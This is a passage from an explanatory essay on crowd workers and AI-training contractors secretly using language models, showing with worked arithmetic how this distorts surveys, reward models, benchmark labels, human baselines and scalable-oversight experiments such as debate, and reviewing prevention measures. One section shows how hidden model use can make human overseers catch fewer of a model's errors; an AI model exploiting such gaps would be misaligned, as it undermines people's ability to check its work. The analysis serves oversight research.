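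Rothschild and colleagues object that claims of a crisis aren't backed by reproducible demonstrations of real-world impact. That seems fair for experiments, since both projections are simulations. The shift that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues measured on MTurk is closer to such a demonstration, but it concerns a single survey question, not an experiment. Still, model use is probably well above 1% in surveys that ask for writing, and the simulated errors follow from simple arithmetic at higher rates of use.

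### Why agreement can mislead

Researchers often ask several workers the same question and take the majority answer, assuming that different people make different mistakes. That assumption is weaker when the workers use the same model.

Suppose three workers each have an 80% chance of correctly answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment contains a threat. If they work independently, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

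If two of them instead paste in the same answer from a model that is also 80% accurate, that answer always wins the vote, whatever the third worker says. The majority is then right only 80% of the time, the same as a single worker.

| Where the answers come from | All three agree | Majority is right | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent workers | 52% | 89.6% | 1.5% |
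| Two paste the same model's answer | 68% | 80% | 5.9% |
| All three paste it | 100% | 80% | 20% |

Agreement rises as accuracy falls, so a researcher who uses agreement to judge quality would prefer the worst of the three datasets. Sending disputed questions to an extra worker, the usual remedy, also becomes less effective because fewer of the wrong answers cause a dispute.

The result depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time, two workers who paste its answer raise the majority's accuracy from 89.6% to 95%. So undisclosed model use can improve the data for questions with a correct answer, if the model is more accurate than the independent majority it replaces. But the researcher still can't tell whether it is from the workers' agreement. The same problem arises when companies use workers' labels to train and test AI systems.

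### Which studies are most exposed?

Lin's *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* sorts online research into three zones of vulnerability. Text-heavy tasks carry the highest risk. Browser-based psychological experiments, such as reaction-time tests, are an emerging vulnerability. Studies that supervise participants or verify their identity carry a lower risk.

These zones are a better guide to how likely it is that model output will enter the data than to how much harm it would do there. To judge the harm, Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that researchers ask whether the data are meant to represent human behavior, preferences or opinions and, if so, whether the diversity of the responses matters. They expect the most damage when both answers are yes.

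Opinion research meets both conditions. Veselovsky and colleagues give the example of attitudes to climate change, where earlier work found that models' answers to multiple-choice questions lean toward environmental protection and align best with the views of liberal, wealthy people. Model use could therefore make a population look more concerned about the climate than it is. Lin adds that even modest contamination can compress the extremes of opinion. If 6% of people hold a strong minority view and a model never expresses it, a sample with one third model answers will show 4%. A pollster might consider the difference small, but a researcher who wants to interview people with that view would find a third fewer of them.

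Studies of language and creativity are exposed for the same reason, since they often measure variation between people. A model's fluent answer can also hide the spelling mistakes, unusual phrases and half-finished thoughts that a linguist might be looking for. In Sehgal and colleagues' records, 11.9% of the assisted submissions had help with creative work, while 52.2% had help with knowledge or reasoning. Tests of knowledge and reasoning are therefore also at risk, even when they require no writing.

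Small effects are easier to distort than large ones. If 10% of answers come from a model and those answers show an effect of one standard deviation, a true effect of 0.10 is measured as 0.19, almost double, while a true effect of 0.80 is measured as 0.82. Many behavioral studies look for small effects, and a researcher who finds 0.19 where theory predicts 0.10 may welcome the stronger result.

Undisclosed model use poses the least risk to tasks that call for a correct or useful result that someone can check, such as the date on a scanned receipt. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating model use with cheating. Their keyword results support this, since a company that wanted informative summaries for its website would have been better served by the ones labeled as model-written. But a buyer who doesn't know that a model did the work can't compare its price with that of using the model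 directly, or look for the mistakes that models tend to make.

In some studies, the assistance may be part of what the researcher should measure. Veselovsky and colleagues ask whether text written with a spellchecker counts as synthetic, and expect people to draw the line differently as models become part of everyday work. Lin argues that researchers need to specify which "target cognitive system" they are studying, which could be a person alone or a person with their usual tools. Banning chatbots might make the data less realistic in a study of how people write job applications today, but a study of what people remember from an article couldn't use a chatbot's answer, however accurate, because it wouldn't show what the person remembered.

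## What does it do to AI training labels and to experiments on human oversight?

Companies and researchers also use answers from paid workers to build and test AI systems. Velutharambath and colleagues found that of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 58 had used crowdsourcing to evaluate a model's output and 38 to train a model. If workers secretly get their answers from a language model, the new system learns another model's preferences, and a comparison between people and AI becomes partly a comparison between two AIs. Undisclosed model use can also distort oversight experiments, which test whether people given some form of help can judge AI output that they could not reliably judge alone.

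Several press reports describe workers at labeling companies using models against the rules. None measures the number of labels affected or their effect on a finished model, so the size of the damage mostly has to be estimated by calculation.

### How a worker's choice shapes a model

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A worker reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

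OpenAI also pays contractors to rate single answers in real ChatGPT conversations, under the name Project Lily. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the contractors judge whether an answer addresses the question and whether it overuses emojis, flattery, a patronizing tone or "AI-speak". If a contractor pastes the conversation into a chatbot and submits its verdict, OpenAI receives a language model's judgment instead of a person's, even on whether the answer overuses AI-speak.

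Even a small share of such verdicts can weaken what the reward model learns. A common form of reward model gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

which means that the gap between the two scores is ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), where *P* is the share of workers who choose A. Suppose that people prefer the shorter of two answers 70% of the time, but a chatbot prefers it only 30% of the time. With honest labels, the reward model scores the shorter answer 0.85 higher. If the chatbot makes a fifth of the choices, the shorter answer wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the time, and the gap falls to 0.49. A fifth of the labels has removed 42% of the reward for brevity. If the chatbot made half the choices, the reward would disappear.

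Careless workers would do less harm than the chatbot in this example. If a fifth of the workers chose at random, the shorter answer would win 66% of the time and the gap would be 0.66. But a human label can also be as bad as a model's. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that one contractor told 404 Media they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. If a fifth of the workers always chose the answer they liked less, the gap would fall to 0.49, the same as with the chatbot.

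A model's preferences can still be useful for training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels about harmlessness with a model's judgments, guided by a written list of principles. A developer who does this knows which model made the choices and can compare a sample of them with human choices. If contractors use a model in secret, the developer may not know that there are any model choices to compare.

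### Reports from the labeling companies

The best-known case concerns Scale AI, a company that hires people to label and write training data. In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in it, and *Inc.* magazine then published an investigation based on internal documents. Landymore summarizes the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors to "Bulba Experts", a program to train Google's AI systems, flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

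A worker who writes out the reasoning behind an answer is supposed to show a model how an expert thinks, and a chatbot's imitation of that reasoning doesn't do this. Many contributors reportedly lacked the degrees that clients had asked for, and a former manager said that nobody checked. Supervisors were told to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool marketed as a detector of ChatGPT's writing. Some of the people they caught used a VPN to return.

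Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents support the claim that workers submitted model-written text, but they don't show how much of it Google received. Landymore speculates that this text might explain some errors in Google's AI search summaries, but he offers no evidence.

HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* retells similar accounts from interviews that AI trainers gave to *New Scientist* under false names. "Alice" said every company she had worked for banned chatbots and tried to catch people who used them, but caught only the most careless. "Bob" had used AI himself before his employer promoted him to look for others who did. His team took screenshots of workers' screens at random moments and sometimes saw ChatGPT open in another tab. "Carol" began by asking a model to check her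 work against the guidelines because she feared losing her income. She now uses one model to help write a scenario and another to produce the accompanying files.

Carol's case is harder to classify than Bob's screenshots suggest. At first she did the work herself and used a model to check it for mistakes, which may have improved it. By the end, two models were supplying much of the content. A company that only asks whether a worker has used AI would treat both stages alike.

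For the most recent report, in September 2026, Cox interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. Two of them said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. A fourth person, who had trained models for several companies, described the deliberate bad choices mentioned above. According to internal documents, some projects had more than 10,000 contractors. Those who reviewed other contractors' work were told not to use AI, including Grammarly and translation tools. They were also told not to use AI detectors, which were described in the documents as unreliable. Instead, they were supposed to look at the overall pattern, and never tell a contractor what had made them suspicious.

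Mercor, a company that had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. This is much stricter than academic crowdsourcing, where requesters approve nearly all assisted submissions. Dismissals show that some contractors are caught, but not how many use models. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught among thousands, which is too vague to give a rate and leaves out anyone who was never caught.

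Low pay probably explains part of the behavior, as Alice argued, but not all of it. Tom's Hardware reports that Project Lily paid more than $50 an hour for work that one reviewer described as "very rote". The contractor who shared a termination letter with Cox said they had needed "a little boost" and found no joy in the work.

Researchers who find model-written text in their data don't always exclude it. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 respondents had noticed such text. Of these, 25 excluded it, 12 kept it with a label, 11 set it aside for separate analysis and six kept it without any special treatment. Respondents could give more than one answer, and the survey did not establish how many of those six used the data for training.

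### Does training on model output ruin a model?

News stories about cheating contractors often mention "model collapse", the decline of a model that learns from other models' output. The best-known evidence comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), in which Shumailov and colleagues trained a model, used it to generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Over the generations, the models lost information about the original data, beginning with its rarest parts.

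For example, suppose that 1% of human sentences contain a certain rare idiom. A sample of 100 sentences has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not containing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the idiom will never write it, and neither will any later model that learns only from the first model's output.

Keeping human data changes the result. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found only minor degradation when they preserved 10% of the original data in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two procedures. In one, each generation's output replaced the previous data, while in the other, it was added to everything collected so far, including the original human data. For a simple linear model, they showed that replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, *n*, but accumulation multiplies the first generation's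 error only by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations the error is ten times as large with replacement, but only 1.55 times as large with accumulation. Their experiments with language models and image generators pointed the same way.

Developers mix labeling companies' work with a lot of other data, unlike in the replacement experiment. HuffPost Greece also quotes Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham, who considers collapse a worst case that probably isn't happening in practice, since even 10% human data is enough to avoid it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* cautions that the contractors' accounts do not prove that OpenAI's models have collapsed.

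But labels can be inaccurate even if the model avoids collapse. In the example of the two answers, people made 80% of the choices, and the reward for brevity still fell by 42%. This distortion can happen in one round of training, without making the model worse at anything developers usually measure. The chatbot would write longer answers than people want, and if other contractors used the same model to evaluate it, they would rate the long answers favorably.

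### Tests with a model in the answer key

Gold labels are human answers that a developer treats as correct when testing a model. If workers secretly used a language model to produce some of them, any system that makes the same mistakes as that model will be marked correct on those items.

Suppose honest workers always label a test's yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A is right 90% of the time, model B is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If some workers paste in A's answers, A matches all of those labels, including the wrong ones. B matches them only when both models are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the time.

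| Share of labels supplied by A | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| 40% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Once A supplies more than about 26% of the labels, the test ranks the worse model first. Real models often make the same mistakes, in which case B's score would rise too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models used as judges favor models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as their abilities improve. Contaminated labels could therefore make AI systems in general look more accurate than they are, even if their ranking stays the same.

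#### When the human baseline isn't human

A human baseline is people's score on a test that a developer also gives to a model. Developers can use it to claim, for example, that a model outperforms doctors or still falls short of expert virologists. If some of the people used a model, the baseline becomes a weighted average of human and model scores.

Suppose experts score 70% on a biology test and a new model scores 75%. If 30% of the experts secretly use that model, the baseline rises to 71.5%, and the new model still scores higher. If they use a stronger model that scores 90%, the baseline rises to 76%, and the new model now appears slightly worse than an expert. In a test of dangerous abilities, this error would make the new model seem safer than it is.

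A reader can detect such a problem only if the developer describes how it tested people. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should report how many people took part, how they performed, the test conditions, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. If a developer summarizes human performance with something other than the average or the measure it used for the model, it should explain why. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one was inappropriate or not feasible, and should offer and justify another point of comparison.

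When describing testing conditions, researchers could report whether participants could use AI, whether the instructions prohibited it and how anyone checked. Saying that "participants had internet access" is no longer enough, because internet access now includes chatbots. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, argued that baselines often lack the rigor and detail needed for a fair comparison, and proposed a broader reporting checklist. Velutharambath and colleagues add that researchers who remove suspected model users should disclose their criteria and compare the results before and after. For a human baseline, that comparison would show whether a claim such as "better than experts" depends on who was removed.

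### What an oversight experiment compares

Researchers worry that AI systems will produce work that the people responsible for them can't evaluate, such as a long proof or a complicated program. To test whether help would let people evaluate such work, researchers need questions whose answers they know but their participants don't. One group of participants answers unaided, while another gets help, such as a conversation with an AI assistant, a written critique or a debate between two advisers who defend opposing answers. Researchers then estimate the effect of the help from the difference in accuracy between the groups.

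The first such experiments with language models appeared in 2022, before ChatGPT. For *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic gave people hard exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than people working alone, and better than the assistant alone.

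Parrish and colleagues (2022) had less success with debate. People who had read a long text wrote one argument for a correct answer and another for an incorrect one, and judges who had not read the whole text chose between the answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, although selected excerpts from the text did. In a second study the same year, adding a round of counter-arguments did not help either.

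Later experiments found larger benefits. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the text nor a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged disputed COVID-19 claims, and debate made their judgments about ten percentage points more accurate than a single adviser did.

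These designs differ in how much an outside chatbot could help a judge. An exam question is self-contained, so a judge in an experiment like Bowman and colleagues' could now paste it into a chatbot and copy the reply. A judge could check a claim about COVID-19 just as easily. A question about a story is harder, because a judge who can't see the story can't paste it in. Researchers hide the story so that the adviser knows more than the judge, but this also limits how much a chatbot can help. If the story is available online, a chatbot could still help, because the judge might find the text or the chatbot might have been trained on it.

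### If a fifth of the judges secretly use a model

Suppose that judges are right 60% of the time without help and 75% with it, a gain of 15 points. If a fifth of the judges in each group instead copy the answers of an outside model that is right 90% of the time, the unaided group scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66%, and the aided group scores 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 90 = 78%. Both groups look more accurate, but the measured gain shrinks to 12 points because the help can affect only four fifths of the judges.

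| Who secretly uses the model | Unaided | Aided | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| A fifth of both groups | 66% | 78% | 12 points |
| A fifth of the unaided group only | 66% | 75% | 9 points |
| A fifth of the aided group only | 60% | 78% | 18 points |

Uneven use does more damage. If only unaided judges use the model, the measured gain falls to nine points, and it would fall to zero if half of them used it. If only aided judges use it, the measured gain includes three points that the help did not produce. Researchers who know that both groups used a model equally can correct the measured gain by dividing it by the share of honest judges (12 / 0.8 = 15), but they can't do this when the rates differ and are unknown.

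No experiment has settled whether aided or unaided judges would use a chatbot more, and the answer probably depends on the kind of help the aided judges get. Unaided judges have more to gain from a chatbot, because they have a hard question and nothing to consult. But aided judges may have a long debate to read, and a chatbot can summarize it in seconds.

To have the same 80% chance of detecting the smaller gain, a researcher needs about 216 independent judgments in each group instead of 150.

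#### Higher accuracy, fewer errors caught

Overall accuracy can hide a worse problem if the outside model is the one the judges are supposed to check. Suppose this model is right 90% of the time and always defends its answers when asked. Unaided judges accept 62% of its right answers and catch 40% of its wrong ones, so they are right about 60% of the time overall.

If a fifth of them ask the same model, that fifth will accept all of its answers. The group then accepts about 70% of the right answers and its overall accuracy rises to 66%, but it catches only 32% of the wrong ones. The judges would appear to have improved, even though they had become worse at catching the model's errors, which is the main purpose of human oversight.

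A researcher could notice this by reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong answers. It would not show in an overall score, because there are nine right answers for every wrong one.

#### How likely is it?

No one appears to have published a measurement of how many judges in an oversight experiment secretly used a model. The one-fifth share used in the example is an assumption, and the closest evidence comes from other kinds of study. Sehgal and colleagues found a rate of 1% across all submissions on Prolific. At that rate, the measured gain in the example would be 14.85 points instead of 15, a difference too small to matter.

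Judges in oversight experiments may use models more often than that, because their tasks are often long and difficult and tend to pay relatively well. Sehgal and colleagues found more assistance in studies that paid more. Judges usually answer by picking an option, so a paste log would show little sign of model use. But a small group of judges whom the researchers know and supervise may use models less than anonymous workers do.

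For at least one experiment, the published results limit how much hidden use of language models could have exaggerated the benefit of debate. Khan and colleagues also tested language models as judges. Without the text or a debate, these models were right 48% of the time, so a person in the unaided group who asked a similar model would have gained nothing. After reading a debate, the models were right 76% of the time, compared with 88% for people. An aided judge who let such a model decide would probably have done worse, so the 28-point benefit that Khan and colleagues measured would be too low. This reasoning may not apply to an experiment run today, because a judge could now consult a much stronger model.

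## Can researchers and platforms prevent it?

Researchers can reduce undisclosed model use, but no measure tested so far has reliably eliminated it. Some measures also make the remaining answers worse or the remaining model use harder to detect. Platforms can, for example, check identities and compare a worker's behavior across studies, which a single researcher can't do, but these safeguards sometimes penalize honest workers.

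### Asking workers and slowing them down

The largest test is the second study in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, run on Prolific on July 23, 2023. The researchers paid 720 workers £10 an hour to summarize medical abstracts, as in the first study, and randomly split them into nine groups of about 80, one for each combination of three sets of instructions and three versions of the page.

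One set of instructions said only that the researchers expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some by hand. A second made an indirect request, asking for the "best human generated responses possible" in workers' own words. A third directly asked workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and said the researchers would monitor for it. The page either showed the abstract as ordinary text, showed it as an image so workers could not copy the text, or blocked copying and pasting.

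The team estimated model use in each group by averaging its classifier's probabilities:

| Instructions | Ordinary page | Abstract as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Overall, model use fell from 27.6% to 15.8%, a drop of about 43%, which the team describes as about half. Even when a requester combined a direct request with a barrier, about 16 in every 100 summaries would still have been model-written. Averaged across the table, the direct request lowered use by about six percentage points, the image by about eight and the paste block by about seven. The indirect request lowered it by only about two points, which could be chance.

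The real fall may be larger or smaller, because the classifier makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged enough human writing to add five points to each group's figure, the true figures would be 22.6% and 10.8%, a fall of 52%. But workers who expect monitoring may rewrite a model's text more thoroughly, in which case the classifier would miss more of it and the real fall would be smaller.

After the task, the team asked workers whether they had used AI and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. On the ordinary page, the direct request cut admissions from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of model use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The request apparently discouraged workers from admitting model use more than it discouraged the use itself. Across all nine groups, 31 workers showed stronger signs of model use, such as an impossibly fast finish or formatting left over from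 ChatGPT, and only 11 of them admitted it.

The barriers probably work because they stop workers from saving time by using a model. According to the published version of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, workers who admitted using a model finished 21.9% faster than the others, but they saved no significant time in the groups with a barrier. A barrier therefore works only until a tool can get around it. OpenAI announced in September 2023, two months after the experiment, that ChatGPT could accept images.

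But workers who received the direct request kept 5.8% fewer of the keywords that carry an abstract's essential information in their summaries. The team suspects that they avoided reusing phrases from the abstract in case it looked like cheating. Because the measure counts the abstract's own keywords, accurate rewording also lowers the score, so the loss of quality may be smaller than it looks.

### When a barrier makes the answers worse

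Xu and Malkin tested a request and a barrier in their drone survey. For the request, 50 people on Prolific first saw a page that explained why the researchers needed real opinions and asked them to agree not to use AI. The paste rules and self-reports flagged none of them, compared with four of the 50 people (8%) who took the survey without this page.

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.970), but the samples were too small to show whether the request had an effect. The p-value is so high mainly because Xu and Malkin corrected it for the many comparisons in their paper. Without the correction, the same counts give a p-value of about 0.12. The researchers would have needed about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%.

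They tested the barrier on MTurk by blocking copying and pasting for 51 people. The share who admitted using a model fell only slightly, from 38.8% to 31.4%. They suspected at least 27.5% of the 51 of using a model, but this figure isn't comparable to the 83.7% they had flagged on the ordinary page, because the earlier figure depended on paste records, which the block removed.

Another 29.4% gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Keystroke data were missing for 13.7%, which happened in no other version of the survey. These workers may have disabled the page's script and then pasted freely.

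A barrier makes using a model slower, but it doesn't raise the pay for careful writing. Suppose, with invented times, that a survey pays $1.25. Careful answers take five minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. Pasting from a chatbot takes two minutes, or $37.50 an hour. One-word answers take a minute and a half, but the requester rejects half of them, so they earn $25 an hour. A worker who cares only about money will use the chatbot. If the requester blocks pasting, retyping the chatbot's answers takes six minutes, or $12.50 an hour. One-word answers then pay best, and careful writing would overtake them only if the requester rejected more than 70% of them.

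Some workers may also be unable to write a better answer. Model text can hide a worker's poor English or lack of interest, and blocking the model exposes these problems without fixing them.

Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave pasting enabled and record it, though they suspect that a block would work better on platforms other than MTurk. Velutharambath and colleagues instead recommend technical barriers, where feasible, for studies that need unaided answers. In the 2023 experiment, when workers were directly asked not to use models, blocking paste cut estimated use from 24.0% to 15.8%. As a rough comparison, leaving pasting enabled would work better only if researchers could use the paste log to identify more than a third of the model users and discard their answers. The log would also flag some people who had pasted their own writing.

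Some researchers use several barriers at once. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants had to work in full-screen mode, pass a check that they had read the AI policy, and write without pasting text from elsewhere. After six warnings, the session ended and the researchers excluded the submission. These measures make it harder to open a chatbot in another tab, but they can't stop someone from using a phone.

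*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* recommends stating clearly that the study prohibits AI and asking participants to confirm a pledge. But it warns that such a statement may suggest that cheating is widespread and discourage people who value a fair study.

### What platforms check

Prolific tries to keep dishonest participants out before a study begins. *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research* (Denison, 2025) describes strict onboarding and live identity checks. Prolific also says it audits its whole pool every two months and conducts hundreds of manual reviews a day. Identity checks make it harder for one person to run many accounts, but a verified worker can still consult a chatbot or hand the survey to an AI agent.

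Researchers can also add Prolific's two detection tools to a study. According to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, the LLM check covers only free-text questions, while the bot check looks for agents on questions of every type. By Prolific's own figures, the LLM check misses about a fifth of model-assisted answers. Neither check covers a person who asks a chatbot which option to choose.

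Prolific backs the bot check with a refund. Its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises "twice your money back for any AI agent our powerful study checks miss", but the detailed terms are narrower. If the bot check flags a submission as "low authenticity", the researcher receives "double the costs for that submission as Prolific credits". The costs include the participant's reward, the platform fee and any VAT, and researchers can't exchange the credits for cash.

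The "study checks" in the promise must mean the screening before a study, because Prolific pays only if its own bot check later catches the agent. If the bot check also misses the agent, the researcher gets nothing, even with other evidence that an agent answered. The guarantee also doesn't cover people who paste from ChatGPT, who are the more common problem. It gives Prolific a financial reason to keep out agents it can detect, but researchers can't tell from the number of refunds how many agents escape detection.

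### Vetting workers across studies

Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine evidence about each worker from many studies, because 5% of workers accounted for nearly two thirds of the assisted submissions in their records. They cite earlier research in which this kind of vetting, by the recruitment company CloudResearch, improved the quality of MTurk data.

A detector's occasional mistakes matter less when a platform combines its results across many submissions. Suppose a platform checks 200 open-ended submissions from each worker with a detector that catches 79% of assisted answers and wrongly flags 0.6% of the others, which are Prolific's figures for its LLM check. A worker who never uses a model would get 1.2 wrong flags on average. The heaviest users in Sehgal and colleagues' records had help with about 5.5% of their submissions, so a similar worker would get about ten flags.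 If the platform removed everyone with at least five flags, it would remove nearly all workers who use models that heavily and fewer than 1% of those who never use one.

But the detector may wrongly flag some workers more often than others. Someone who drafts answers in a word processor, for example, may trigger it repeatedly. If it wrongly flagged 5% of that person's submissions, they would also collect about ten flags, and the platform could not distinguish them from a heavy model user. Repeated flags should therefore lead to a conversation with the worker or a supervised test, not automatic removal.

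The benefit is also uncertain. Sehgal and colleagues identified the heaviest users after counting all their assisted submissions, but a platform would have to predict who they will be. Even if it predicted perfectly, excluding them would only lower the rate of assisted submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%. The platform would also lose a good deal of unassisted work, because the study's figures imply that these workers supplied about 12% of all submissions, nearly all without assistance. Vetting looks most useful for deciding who can enter studies that are especially vulnerable to model use.

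Xu and Malkin want platforms to make it easier to report suspected model use and to stop workers from escaping a bad reputation by opening a new account. They also suggest locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams.

### What researchers do in practice

Velutharambath and colleagues found in a survey that researchers use these measures unevenly. Of the 100 respondents who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had noticed model use. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had.

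Of those 44 researchers, 41 had expected model use and 31 had taken precautions. The most common precautions were warnings (21 researchers) and attention checks (19), followed by blocking copy and paste (10) and CAPTCHA tests (6). Ten had taken no precautions, and half of them hadn't known what to do. These numbers can't show which precautions work, because they come only from researchers who had noticed model use and so leave out anyone whose precautions had prevented it entirely.

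Researchers also had no common practice for dealing with the workers. Some rejected submissions or blocked workers, seven confronted the workers, seven reported them to the platform, seven withheld payment and 13 took no action. A worker could be paid for one study and blocked after another for the same behavior.

### What prevention costs workers

The most direct harm is that honest workers may lose pay for work they did. Prolific tells participants that its checks wrongly flag 0.6% of genuine submissions. In a January 2026 audit, it flagged 0.8% of responses across the platform for AI-generated content. If both figures describe the same check, about three quarters of the flagged responses were genuine. Prolific says it removes most participants flagged for AI use before they reach other studies, so a mistake could cost someone future income as well as one payment. Manual reviews may correct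 some of these errors, but the company has not published enough to show how many.

Prolific advises researchers to read a flagged response and consider any explanation from the participant before rejecting it, and to refer unclear cases to its support team. Researchers can also pay everyone, as Xu and Malkin did, and exclude doubtful answers from the analysis without having to prove misconduct. Paying the four people Xu and Malkin flagged in the basic Prolific survey cost $5. However, paying for doubtful answers does nothing to deter model use. Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) notes that fraudulent responses complicate compensation.

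Monitoring intrudes on honest workers too, even when the consent form mentions it, as Xu and Malkin's did. A keystroke log can capture sentences that a participant deleted or a private message they pasted by accident. Xu and Malkin suggest recording participants' screens as a last resort. They acknowledge that this would be more invasive, and people could still get around it.

Preventive measures burden some workers more than others. A ban on all AI tools can take away a second-language writer's translator or grammar checker, even if the opinion is entirely their own. Screen-reading software may be unable to read an abstract shown as an image. A paste block can stop people from using the software they find most comfortable to write in. Dictation leaves few keystrokes, so checks based on typing may wrongly flag people who use it. Prolific acknowledges that such checks, used alone, wrongly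 flag fast typists and people working from notes.

Prolific also tells researchers not to use the bot check in studies that require assistive technology, because it may wrongly flag participants. But a disabled worker who uses the same technology in an ordinary study could still be wrongly flagged. Researchers could ask participants about such tools beforehand and offer those who use them another way to take part.

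### When to allow disclosed use

These drawbacks are easier to justify when a study depends on unaided human thought. If the requester mainly needs an accurate result, such as a corrected transcript, banning language models may only take away a useful tool.

Researchers disagree about when model use is acceptable. Of the 120 who gave Velutharambath and colleagues their views, 14 said it never is, and 61 described situations in which some assistance might be acceptable. The most common was editing or grammar correction (22), and six mentioned support for non-native speakers. Forty would allow unrestricted use, mostly in studies of how people use language models.

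WU Vienna notes that Prolific tells participants not to use language models unless a study permits it. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend that researchers give workers examples of allowed and prohibited uses, then ask which tool they used, for what, and how much they relied on it. Researchers can then compare results from assisted and unassisted answers.

Such a policy works only if workers can be honest without losing money. The steep fall in admissions in the 2023 experiment suggests that a ban can keep researchers from learning whether workers used a model. Velutharambath and colleagues' own survey had no rule against AI, and nine of the 155 researchers who took it said they had used AI to fill in some answers. Allowing models would probably also increase their use, so it makes little sense where even a small amount would ruin the data.

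Readers of a study need disclosure too. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers state which tasks they used AI for, how many respondents were human, and how people validated the work. The proposal concerns researchers' own use of AI, but researchers who haven't checked for hidden use by participants may not be able to count the human respondents accurately.

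One researcher told Velutharambath and colleagues that if a model's output is good enough, "there is no reason to crowdsource in the first place". That is a good argument against paying someone only to copy a question into a chatbot, but it doesn't apply if the worker also corrects the output or adds knowledge the model lacks. Even then, the requester could supply the model's draft and pay the worker to check it.

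## How do pipelines in which models draft and people check work?

Hybrid pipelines openly divide a task between a language model and people. They differ mainly in what people see before they answer. In some pipelines, people edit a model's draft. In others, they check labels that the model was unsure about, or they label the original item without seeing the model's answer and the requester combines the two labels.

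### A model writes and people revise

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, used this arrangement to build training data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers had written most of the earlier examples. To save time they tended to reuse a few sentence patterns, and models learned the patterns instead of the reasoning. The researchers wanted more variety from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, and left the judging to people. Their process had four steps:

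1. They trained a classifier on MultiNLI, an existing crowd-written dataset, and picked out the quarter of its examples on which the classifier's confidence had varied most during training.
2. For each of these they found four similar examples with the same label, showed GPT-3 all five, and had it write new ones on the same pattern. From an example about the chance of a defect, GPT-3 produced a pair of sentences about vacant and occupied seats.
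3. A program removed obvious failures, such as copies, and kept the half of the new examples that looked hardest for the classifier.
4. Two MTurk workers reviewed each remaining example, which came without a label. They could discard it, revise it slightly or leave it alone, and they chose the label themselves.

Workers reviewed 118,724 examples, of which 107,885 were kept. Only 3.54% of those were revised versions, partly because the researchers accepted a revision only when both workers had revised the example. They had also asked for minimal changes, because workers who revised freely in pilots brought back the old patterns.

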